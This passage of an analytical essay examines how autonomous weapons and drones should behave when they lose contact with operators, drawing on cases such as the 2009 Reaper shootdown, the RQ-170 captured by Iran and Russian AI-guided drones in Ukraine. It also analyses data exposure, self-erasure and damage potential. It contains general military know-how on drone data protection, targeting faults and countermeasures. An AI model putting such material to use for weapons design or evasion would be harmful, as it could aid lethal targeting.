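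The better rule depends on how often vehicles come close by chance. Suppose the planners expect ten vehicles to pass within a kilometre, only one of which will be looking for the team. If the drone attacks whichever comes first, there is a 90 percent chance that it exposes the team by attacking someone who would have driven away. If the enemy is already chasing the team, the team is no longer hidden and most vehicles nearby are a threat, so the drone should probably keep shooting.

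Even a drone that holds its fire can give the team away if the enemy hears it, or if it crashes and someone recovers its data.

### The Reaper over Afghanistan

A drone can cause trouble for its commanders just by continuing to fly. On September 13, 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The drone hit a mountainside in a remote part of northern Afghanistan, and the Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries.

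Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* describes this as the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone, although the pilot does not seem to have brought it down alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) relays a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, which says that the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan and repeated attempts to regain control had failed. An F-15E fighter then fired a missile that took out the drone's engine. At the last minute, the operator regained control and deliberately steered the drone into the mountain.

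The Reaper was a remotely piloted aircraft, not a weapon that chose its own targets, and it attacked nobody. Commanders still chose to destroy it rather than let it cross the border, presumably because an armed American drone in another country's airspace could have caused a diplomatic dispute. Frank Hartnett, an Air Force spokesman, told Smithsonian that they gave the order only after "exhausting all options" for regaining control.

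Harwood reports in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that the Air Force did not yet know why it had lost control of the drone. The early accounts therefore cannot show whether different lost-link instructions would have turned it round, but they show how much stopping an unresponsive machine can require. The Air Force had a fighter close enough to catch the Reaper, freedom to fly the fighter there, and time to try other options first. A commander whose loitering munition is 50 kilometres behind enemy lines probably has none of these, and has to decide before launch what the munition will do if it loses its link.

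### Soldiers who lose contact

Armies have always had soldiers who could not reach headquarters, and they usually let them keep fighting. The commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and limits, lets subordinates act when they cannot ask for orders. A company that loses its radios halfway through an attack should work out what the commander would want and do that. If an army trusts a young lieutenant to carry on, it seems odd to insist that a well-tested machine must stop.

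In *Letting Go of the Loop* (2018), Heins, then a US Air Force major at the Naval War College, recommends adapting mission command to autonomous weapons. Under mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. Heins thinks commanders are "right to be wary" of losing control, since they answer for everything done under their command. But he says they must give some of it up or face an enemy whose weapons make decisions faster. In his view, a commander who sets the mission and then lets the weapon work alone still exercises control, but in a different way.

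Michael (2020), also a US Air Force major, makes a similar argument in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He calls mission command a wise approach to using these weapons because it rests on trust and keeps the commander as the ultimate decision-maker.

The comparison with soldiers gets weaker once circumstances change. Suppose a commander orders a patrol to blow up a bridge at 6 a.m. and explains that this is to keep enemy tanks from crossing. The patrol's radio fails on the way. When the patrol arrives, fresh tracks show that the tanks have already crossed, and friendly ambulances are using the bridge to bring back the wounded. A competent sergeant would leave the bridge standing, because the commander would want that despite the wording of the order.

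The sergeant has used knowledge that was not in the order. He knows what tank tracks look like, why ambulances are on the road and that his commander would not want to strand the wounded. He can also ask an ambulance driver what is going on, or borrow a radio. A drone sent to do the same job might have only the bridge's coordinates and a time. Its programmers could add a rule about ambulances, but only if somebody thought of them beforehand.

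*Understanding "The Loop"* (Marra and McNeil, 2012) describes three abilities that engineers use to judge how autonomous a machine is: independence, or how rarely it needs its operator; adaptability, or how well it copes with surroundings it wasn't programmed to expect; and discretion, or how far it can change its plan to complete the mission. A machine that loses its link has to be independent whether or not it is adaptable. Armies try to avoid this mismatch in people by training and testing them before they lead a patrol.

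*The Autonomous Battlefield* predicts that the side that waits for human approval will lose. Even so, it accepts that programming a weapon, which it likens to delegating a task to a trusted subordinate, takes far more rigorous planning in advance. Commanders can mostly rely on a soldier's common sense in conditions they did not anticipate, but they would have to specify beforehand what a weapon should do in such conditions.

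Scharre's book *Army of None* argues for human judgment with the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a satellite warning of an American nuclear attack in 1983. Petrov followed his instinct and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right, and the alarm had been set off by sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre says a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. The story is a good example of a person doubting his instruments, but Petrov had a working telephone, so it doesn't cover lost contact, and one famous success doesn't show how often people judge correctly.

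Soldiers who are out of contact can also keep following out-of-date orders, even though they can use their own judgment. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974, 29 years after Japan surrendered. He had seen leaflets announcing the end of the war but thought they were an enemy trick. He gave up only when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty.

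Better AI could narrow the gap. Software that recognised the ambulances and could reason about the purpose of the order might spare the bridge. Neither the software nor the sergeant would know about a ceasefire signed that morning, but the sergeant might notice that the guns had gone quiet, become suspicious and walk to the next unit to ask.

Another reason to treat machines differently, even if their judgment became as good as a soldier's, is that soldiers who stop in enemy territory may die there. Telling them to give up whenever a radio fails would be cruel as well as impractical. If a drone disengages and the enemy shoots it down, the army loses a drone and perhaps an opportunity. An army can therefore make its machines more cautious than its soldiers, except when people depend on the machine for protection, as the team on the ridge did.

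### What officers think

Analysts often argue that commanders would want a weapon that has lost contact to disengage, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do. The available surveys of military personnel mostly measure how far they trust machines, which is a related but different question.

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider published a survey, around the start of 2018, of people who direct air strikes for American ground troops. According to Michael, who calls the survey limited, respondents saw drones as "riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft". The researchers concluded that troops would be reluctant to delegate decisions to machines where people were in direct contact with the enemy. Respondents with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them, so some of the distrust may come from unfamiliarity. The survey compared crewed aircraft with drones,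 which at the time generally had remote pilots, so it offers only indirect evidence about weapons that continue without a remote pilot.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people respond to hypothetical cases that differ in several features at once, so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise and left humans some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

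The Brookings version of *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. The Modern War Institute's version, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that nearly 100 officers each judged nine scenarios. The more than 800 observations therefore came from fewer than 100 people, and Lushenko did not choose them to represent the American military or even the Army and Navy.

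These results fit the idea that officers would want a weapon to disengage when it loses contact, because a lost link removes the human control that made them trust AI more. But the officers also cared about completing the mission, which a weapon that disengages may fail to do. Lushenko's 2026 article is also about AI in high-level strategic decisions, which usually allow more time for thought than a drone attack does.

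Officers who have written about the subject are often keener on autonomy than the surveys might suggest. *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence* (Hetherington, 2021) used interviews and a case study of American and Chinese forces to compare four types of unmanned aircraft, and recommended giving priority to fully autonomous munitions and to semi-autonomous technology that a human supervises. But Hetherington, Heins and Michael were all US Air Force majors writing papers at military colleges, and people who choose to write about autonomous weapons may well be more interested in using them than their colleagues are.

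*The Autonomous Battlefield* reported in March 2026 that the American services had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations, and that no major command was responsible for developing one. The essay recommends that commanders decide before launch on time limits and conditions for calling off an attack. Although it strongly supports autonomy and would let the weapons keep fighting when the link fails, it also recommends that commanders be able to redirect or abort them after launch if communications allow.

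## How could a machine out of contact reveal protected information?

A machine that has lost contact can reveal protected information, meaning anything classified or sensitive, even if it never attacks. An enemy might watch where it goes, detect its radio signals, study its hardware or read its memory. While the link works, an operator can change the machine's course, switch off its transmitter or tell it to erase its data. Once the link fails, the machine does these things only if someone programmed it to beforehand.

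### The four routes

A machine's movements can show what its side knows. Suppose an army has hidden a radar in a barn. If an enemy drone flies straight to the barn and starts circling, the army learns that the enemy has found the radar. The army will probably move the radar and may start looking for an informer.

A machine's movements can also reveal where it came from. In December 2025, Russia's Defence Ministry published a map of what it claimed were the flight paths of Ukrainian drones heading for President Putin's residence at Valdai. A Russian general named two Ukrainian regions as the launch sites and gave a launch time of about 7:20 p.m., according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian Defence Ministry provides evidence for alleged Ukrainian drone strike* (2025). Ukraine and Western countries dispute Russia's account of the attack, so the map is weak evidence about those flights. But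 any country with good radar coverage could attempt this kind of reconstruction, whether or not the drones had lost contact.

The second route is radio transmission, because an enemy can work out roughly where a signal came from without understanding it. Losing the link can make this worse if designers have programmed the machine to keep transmitting until it gets a reply, since each transmission gives the enemy another chance to detect it. The crew's own equipment may be transmitting too, which could reveal the position of the crew, a valuable target. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has made a point of striking antennas and satellite terminals.

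An enemy who captures the hardware can find out what it is made of, who supplied the parts and how to build a copy. Jacobs reports in *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech* that a small Pentagon team reverse-engineered an Iranian Shahed drone recovered in Ukraine to create LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that American forces have used against Iran. Former defence officials said this was the first time in about half a century that the American military had copied foreign military technology for its own use.

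The machine's memory may hold maps, target lists, recordings, recognition software and the keys that encrypt its communications. Some of this goes out of date quickly. A list of tomorrow's targets is of little use to an enemy next week, although it may still show how the army found them. Recognition software can stay useful for as long as other weapons run the same version.

### The American drone in Iran

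The best-known case of a machine that lost contact and ended up in enemy hands is the RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone. Its operators lost contact with it on November 29, 2011, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011). The drone was on a CIA mission, Martinez (2011) reported in *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*. The NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan said the drone had been over the west of the country when its operators lost control. On December 4 Iran announced that it had the drone, and a few days later it showed the aircraft on television with little more than scuff marks on one wing.

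The Sentinel clearly lost its data link, but the cause is still disputed. Designers had programmed it to fly back to base if the link failed, according to Dawn (2011). It did not return, which is one reason American officials suspected a malfunction. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an Iranian engineer claimed instead that Iranian specialists had cut the drone's communications and guided it to a landing. American officials said there was no evidence of hacking, although Government Executive noted that it was unclear how they would know. A CIA review could not reproduce the malfunction, according to a former intelligence official whose account Iran Times relays from Fox News.

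The Sentinel had protections for its secrets, and at least some seem to have failed. Officials had hoped it would destroy itself. Several of its software packages were supposed to corrupt themselves if the drone's communications equipment did not receive the right checks at certain points, but Government Executive reports that officials did not know which packages were still intact. The drone should also have dumped the intelligence it had collected if it malfunctioned. Iran Times suggests that a faulty data stream may have prevented this, in which case the fault that brought the drone down also disabled a safeguard meant for such a malfunction.

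The Americans considered sending a small team to recover the drone or destroying it with a missile, but Iranian troops found it first. Either option would have meant using force inside Iran over a lost drone.

It is hard to say how much Iran learned. It could examine the drone's shape and radar-absorbing paint directly. American officials worried more about the software. They could change the codes, but someone who understood how the software worked might use that knowledge against other American intelligence systems. In December 2012 an Iranian commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, claimed that Iran had read all the encrypted information on board. "We know each and every step it has taken," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Claims RQ-170 Secrets Cracked*. Iran had obvious reasons to make this claim even if it was false.

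Some American analysts played down the loss. Brookings' *What Does the Downed U.S. Drone in Iran Mean for U.S. Security?* called it more a propaganda victory for Iran than a major one. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* said that if the Iranians had only a pile of wreckage, it would be pretty useless because the software was highly encrypted. This was less reassuring once Iran had shown a nearly intact aircraft on television.

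### The underwater drone seized by China

On December 15, 2016, a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. There is no sign that a lost link contributed to the seizure, although people sometimes cite it as a warning about unmanned machines operating alone. The drone had finished a preset survey route and was returning to its ship, USNS Bowditch, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016). Cronk reports in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* that the Bowditch was trying to retrieve the drone when a small boat from the Chinese vessel reached it first.

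China returned the drone four days later. The Pentagon called the seizure unlawful, while China described the talks over the drone's return as "friendly", according to Spokane Public Radio's *China Returns U.S. Navy Drone Seized In South China Sea* (2016). In those four days China could have examined the drone and its data. But an earlier Pentagon statement, published in Small Wars Journal as *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016), describes the drone as an unclassified type that measures salinity, temperature and the speed of sound in water. Navies use such measurements to predict how sound travels, which helps them find submarines, so the survey route may have hinted at which areas interested the US Navy. This was still a much smaller loss than a stealth aircraft would have been, mostly because the Navy had put little that was secret on board.

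### Strike drones recovered since 2025

Ukraine and Russia constantly recover each other's drones, and their published analyses show how much a modern strike drone can contain. The analyses provide much less evidence about drones that lose contact with their operators, because most of the recovered drones were shot down, crashed or failed to explode.

Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, on June 9, 2025. The drone carried an AI computer and a 128-gigabyte drive, which analysts believe held terrain images for comparison with its camera's view, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). It also carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so any link to its crew ran through that operator's network. Ukraine also exposed part of the supply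 chain by naming one Russian and two Chinese companies as key suppliers, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*.

Recovered software can also reveal plans. CSIS reports that software from V2Us suggested Russia was working on further versions, including one for carrying cargo. Neither CSIS nor Long War Journal says that a V2U was recovered because it lost its link, and V2Us intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem.

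In June 2025, Ukraine examined a new version of the Shahed drone that Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. The drone's computer could select targets by comparing camera images with stored models, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025). Because the drone was shot down, this is evidence of what an enemy can learn from a captured drone, but not of what happens when a link fails.

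The Molniya drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in 2026 had almost no protection for their data. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that killed three civilians on July 6 had no encryption, so investigators could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and code that they said listed the kinds of target it could recognise, such as propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Defenders in the city have since changed the protection around propane tanks to confuse image recognition (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*), though it is unclear whether they got the idea from the code or from seeing what the drones attacked.

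Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reported Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two AI-guided drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that both contained its computers. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians did not appear in the article. These drones had no communications link, so the case shows what a weapon built to work alone may carry but is not evidence about unexpected loss of contact.

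An enemy can also use a captured drone's memory to make an accusation. On January 1, 2026, Russia said it had decoded a file from one of the drones allegedly sent to Valdai, and that the file proved Putin's residence was the target. A Russian admiral handed the drone part to an American military attaché, according to The Jerusalem Post. Kyiv Post's *Moscow Vows to Provide Evidence After US Rejects Claim*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that American security officials had already concluded that Ukraine had not targeted the residence. Even if the file was fake, Ukraine might have struggled to disprove it without publishing its own mission data.

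Losing even a cheap drone can be serious, because thousands of others may run the same software. One Ukrainian specialist estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2U drones a day. If an army launches 40 drones a day and each has a 1 percent chance of coming down intact where the enemy can collect it, the enemy has about a 94 percent chance of getting at least one within a week (1 − 0.99^280). The 1 percent is invented, but an army that launches drones on this scale should assume that the enemy will soon have one to study.

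### More on board, less on the air

When an operator steers a drone by video, the crew keep most of the knowledge behind the attack, including the map, the target list and the orders. They can also recognise a truck by sight, without software. The drone may contain only a camera, a radio, a flight controller and a warhead.

A drone that has to finish its mission without its operators must carry some mission information on board. To navigate without satellites, it may need stored images of the ground, and the area they cover can show where its planners expected it to go. To choose a target, it needs recognition software and a list of what counts as a target. If it may choose among several targets, it also needs a ranking, like the one in the Swedish trial that put an armoured engineering vehicle first. Careful planners will add time limits and areas where it must not attack, which make the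 weapon safer but are also secrets that it carries into enemy territory.

How much extra information a drone must carry depends on what it has to do after losing contact. Software that searches for targets by itself gives away more than target lock, which may need only the last picture of the target and some tracking software. CSIS says that the Molniya's basic guidance follows a moving object that stands out from its background without identifying it. An enemy who captured that version would learn something about Russian engineering but nothing about which targets Russia prefers.

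On the other hand, a drone that needs no operator can stay silent. Meduza reports that the drone that killed the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. A silent drone gives the enemy no control signal to detect or trace, and its crew can leave the launch site as soon as it is in the air. If it has no radio, it also has no communication keys for an enemy to steal. A remote pilot, by contrast, has to stay within reach of the link for the whole flight, and Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine.

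An attack drone can operate without transmitting more easily than a reconnaissance drone, whose purpose is to report what it sees. Kelsey Atherton, writing for C4ISRNET (2019), called a reconnaissance machine that can get through jamming but cannot transmit what it observes "at best, a liability". Such a machine can store its pictures and bring them home, but it then flies back over enemy territory carrying a record of what its side wanted to look at.

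Autonomy reduces the risk that an enemy will intercept protected information in transmission, but increases the risk that the enemy will extract it from a captured machine. That may be a good trade for a cheap drone that carries an old map and usually explodes, but it looks much worse for a reconnaissance aircraft carrying weeks of recordings, particularly if the enemy could recover it intact.

### Why disengaging does not settle the matter

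A weapon that disengages is still somewhere, with everything it carries. Each lost-link behaviour protects some secrets and exposes others.

| Lost-link behaviour | What the enemy may learn | What it may keep from the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a preset point | The direction of the crew or base | Hardware and memory, if the machine gets home |
| Wait | Which area interests its side, and where the machine is if it keeps calling | Hardware and memory, if the link recovers in time |
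| Land or stop | Hardware, and any data that survives | The location of the launch site |
| Destroy itself | That a machine was there, and whatever survives the blast | Most of the hardware and data, if the charge works |
| Keep navigating without attacking | More of the planned route | Hardware and memory, if it reaches safety |
| Finish the attack on a chosen target | That its side had found this target | Most of the hardware and data, if the warhead explodes |
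| Find and attack new targets | What its software looks for | Most of the hardware and data, if the warhead explodes |

Returning is the natural choice for a valuable aircraft from a large airfield, because the enemy already knows where the airfield is. It is riskier for a two-person crew hiding in a line of trees, because a returning drone could reveal their position. Planners can send the drone to a landing place well away from the crew, but this uses battery power and someone has to fetch the drone.

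The longer a drone waits for its link to return, the more time the enemy has to notice it and shoot it down. If it circled over a reconnaissance team on a ridge, it would also show the enemy roughly where to search for the team.

A warhead that explodes destroys the computer next to it and so protects the data, but it would do that equally well over an empty field, so secrecy is not a reason to carry on with the attack. Warheads also fail. Ukrainian officials said that some of the AI-guided drones Russia tested did not detonate and remained intact. If a drone attacks an enemy headquarters and fails to explode, it can be recovered by people who know how to exploit it.

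### Protections and false alarms

The most dependable protection is to load less data, because nobody can recover a target list that was never on the drone. A weapon flying a 40-kilometre route needs images of the ground along that route, with some margin in case it drifts, but not a map of the whole front. The Sentinel's unit followed a similar principle when it swapped the drone's data computers depending on which agency was using the drone. The drawback is that a drone with a narrow map may be unable to get home after a strong wind or a long detour.

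Encryption makes stored data unreadable without a key. It works well for recordings, which the drone can encrypt as it makes them and never needs to read again. Maps and recognition software are harder to protect, because the drone needs access to the key to use them in flight.

Erasing the encryption key can make the data unreadable almost instantly, because a typical key is only 32 bytes long. Overwriting a 128-gigabyte drive at 500 megabytes a second would take more than four minutes. Erasing the key helps only if no other copy is on board and the drone still has enough power and working electronics to erase it, and it does not hide the hardware.

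A self-destruct charge can destroy both the hardware and its data. But it endangers bystanders, adds weight, and gives the crew another explosive to handle, and pieces may survive the blast.

It is difficult to decide when these protections should act. Suppose a force flies 1,000 missions, loses contact with 100 of the drones, and has 5 of those 100 fall into enemy hands. If every drone erases its data as soon as it loses contact, the force protects the data on those 5 but needlessly wipes the other 95. Some of the 95 would have regained contact within seconds and completed their missions. If the erased data includes the map, and jamming has also blocked satellite navigation, a drone may be unable to find its way home, and the enemy could capture a machine that would otherwise have returned. If the drones self-destructed instead of erasing their data, the force would destroy 95 drones that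 the enemy would not have captured, along with the 5 that it would.

Waiting longer to erase data reduces false alarms but leaves less time to act before a crash or capture. A staged response is usually better because each stage erases only what the drone no longer needs. The drone could erase its target list after a few minutes without contact, keep the map while it flies home, and erase the rest if it comes down outside a planned landing area. However, it may be unable to recognise that it has come down in the wrong place if a navigation fault put it there.

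## How much harm could a failing weapon do before anyone can intervene?

A weapon that works perfectly can still do harm if its orders are out of date. A malfunction or enemy deception can also make a weapon attack things its commander never wanted it to attack. An operator who sees the first mistake may be able to prevent a second if the link still works, but a weapon that has lost contact may repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition, power or time.

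The US Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to attack. A commander's level of concern should depend on how likely the weapon is to fail and how much damage it would do if it failed, and losing contact with the weapon mostly affects the amount of damage.

### Damage potential

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon could do before a human corrects it or it stops by itself. This harm depends partly on the hazard of the task, meaning what the weapon carries, what it attacks and who is likely to be nearby. The same fault does more harm in a weapon with a 2,000-pound bomb than in one with a taser, and more over a town than over open sea. According to an account quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, planners of an American drone-boat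 test wanted the boats' autonomy software left off as a precaution until support vessels had towed them well out to sea.

Damage potential also depends on how long people take to correct the fault, how quickly the weapon can attack again, how much ammunition it carries and how large an area it can reach. A munition with a single warhead can make only one wrong strike, even if it is out of contact all day, whereas a gun with thousands of rounds can do a lot of damage in the ten seconds before someone switches it off.

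Losing the link mainly means that operators take longer to correct a failure, and the delay can grow from seconds to hours. Even when the link works, a very fast machine can act before its supervisors can respond. Scharre's example is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes, although people were supervising the market throughout. According to the official report, which other researchers dispute, the crash began when a program completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours.

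### Four weapons that attack radars

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars and could all use the same seeker and software. He asks what would happen with each if the software mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The American HARM is a fast missile that homes in on radars. It flies for about four and a half minutes and its seeker covers a small area, so the crew has to launch it at a known or likely target. If the software fails, the missile can hit only what is in the seeker's view during that flight, and the crew can then stop launching others.

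The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours before diving into a radar. It too can strike only once, but it has far longer to come across the wrong target. After one mistake, the crew can stop launching Harpies, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air. They also know less at launch than a HARM crew, who can check whether the radar they are attacking stands next to a hospital. A Harpy crew can only judge how much harm attacks on radars in the general area would probably cause.

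The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that could each fire several missiles and return to base. Scharre suggests they might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours. One sends a picture of each radar to a person and waits for approval, so faulty software cannot launch a missile unless the person makes a mistake too. If the link fails, the drone cannot receive approval and stops attacking. The other drone needs no approval and could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

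#### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a fault makes each weapon attack every wrong target it meets, and each weapon meets such targets at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that a given weapon attacks at least one wrong target within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/2).

| Weapon | Time spent searching | Average number of wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | 4.5 minutes | 0.04 |
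| Harpy | 2.5 hours | 0.71 |
| Unsupervised drone with four missiles | 8 hours | 3.2 |
| The same drone, if it must stop after 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.25 |

The missile and the Harpy can each strike only once, so their average number of wrong strikes is also their chance of making one, about 4 percent for the missile and 71 percent for the Harpy. The drone would meet an average of four wrong targets per flight but strike an average of 3.2, because it sometimes meets fewer than four and can never hit more than four. In about 57 percent of flights, it would fire all its missiles at wrong targets.

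Stopping after 30 minutes prevents more than 90 percent of the wrong strikes, even with the same software. Human approval also helps, even if the operator is careless. If an operator approves every target the drone proposes but checks the result of each strike and halts the mission after the first mistake, the drone makes at most one wrong strike. If the operator also rejects nine out of ten wrong targets, the chance of any wrong strike in eight hours falls to about 33 percent.

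Giving every weapon the same rate of encounters overstates the risk from the missile, because its crew aims it at a particular radar. It probably understates the risk from the drone, which could roam over thousands of miles. Assuming that the software attacks every wrong target probably overstates the risk from all the weapons. If it attacked only one in ten, the Harpy's chance of a wrong strike would fall to about 12 percent and the eight-hour drone's average number of wrong strikes to about 0.4. The example also leaves out genuine targets. A Harpy that finds an enemy radar before a wrong target destroys itself there, and a drone that fires at enemy radars has fewer missiles left to fire at wrong targets.

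Assuming that wrong targets turn up at random makes the 30-minute limit look more effective, but real ones are often close together. A drone that passed a friendly airfield with several radars might fire all four missiles in ten minutes, and the limit would not protect any of the radars. The limit also works only if the fault has not affected the drone's clock.

Target lock does much better on this measure because it operates only briefly. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones that had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The formula gives a 0.25 percent chance of meeting a wrong target in that time. But a test that counts hits on the right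 vehicle is weak evidence of how often the guidance would switch to the wrong one in traffic.

### The same fault in every copy

An army seldom has just one copy of a weapon, and all the copies usually run the same software. Scharre therefore recommends adding up the damage potential of all weapons of one type operating at once. If 20 Harpies with the fault in the example were in the air, they would make about 14 wrong strikes on average, compared with 3.2 for the single drone. Stopping further launches would not prevent those strikes, because the Harpies would already be in the air.

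People also make deadly mistakes, but different people tend to make different ones. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make the same mistake in the same way, whereas copies of a program can. He describes how eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had missed the problem, even though the date line was well known. The F-22s had pilots to deal with the failure, which shut down the computers rather than causing the aircraft to fire.

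Operators can also lose contact with a whole fleet at once. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage cut off two dozen unmanned vessels during a US Navy test off California and halted operations for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report carried by Marine Link (2026). The boats were left bobbing in the water, but if they had been weapons with a shared targeting fault and instructions to continue without contact, operators could not have stopped any of them until service returned.

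A fleet that stops all at once can also cause problems. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, software from the American company Anduril, when boats rejected their inputs and idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. This account comes from Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a hostile blog post that draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, which covered Anduril's setbacks in *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025). The Navy said it handled the exercise safely. Drifting boats are a much smaller problem than boats that keep attacking, unless the water around them is crowded.

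### Why testing does not find every fault

Better software and more testing would make all these failures less likely. But Charles Perrow argued in his normal accident theory that they cannot prevent every accident in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to others before people have time to react. Small faults that are harmless on their own combine in ways nobody foresaw. Such accidents may be very rare, but some are bound to happen over a long enough period.

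Perrow's classic case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the backup system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. Another valve then stuck open, and the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to notice.

Scharre sees the same pattern in the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing everyone on board. On March 24, a Patriot's software misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that attacks radars. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed, and the operator accepted the computer's classification and approved the shot. On April 2, another Patriot falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator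 brought the battery to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that it was in an automatic mode and would fire immediately. The interceptor hit an American Navy fighter.

These two mistakes made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign, but they were extremely rare compared with the number of opportunities for error. The invading coalition had 60 Patriot batteries, its aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory panel thought the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 wrong engagements in a million encounters.

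Even that level of safety is hard to establish by testing. To be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a mistake, and those encounters would have to resemble the ones the weapon will meet in battle.

Modern AI makes this harder. The Patriot follows rules that engineers wrote, so they can usually work out afterwards what went wrong. ARI, an American AI policy group, argued in an April 2026 report that software trained on examples can lose accuracy rapidly and without warning when its surroundings differ from those examples. The report's example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany. If a weapon that has lost contact also loses its navigation, it could drift over unfamiliar terrain, and its software could then lose accuracy too.

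Recent American drone boat trials suggest that combined software and communication failures are ordinary. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another manufacturer's boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) reports that in a test weeks earlier, a support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. DroneXL's *US Navy Drone Boat Program Faces Crashes* (2025) reports that sources blamed a combination of software errors and communication breakdowns between the boats' control systems and separate autonomy software. L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, said it stood behind its products' safety.

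Those accounts are evidence that autonomous boats still have basic faults. They are no basis for estimating how often a finished weapon would attack the wrong target, because nobody was firing weapons and prototypes are expected to fail in tests.

Some organisations run dangerous machines with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. When an admiral testified about the programme in 2003, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under it. Scharre accepts that this is impressive, but doubts that many armed forces could apply the same standards to every autonomous weapon they own. A navy can spend years certifying one submarine, but doing so would make little sense for a drone that costs a few thousand dollars and flies once.

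### When an enemy causes the fault

An enemy might try to cause the same kinds of failure by altering a weapon's software, feeding it false data or exploiting its predictable reactions. The last method doesn't require access to the weapon's computer. For example, people in Zaporizhzhia now try to confuse Russian drones by stretching plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks, according to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* ("AI chose the target itself, three dead"). It is unclear whether the sheets work.

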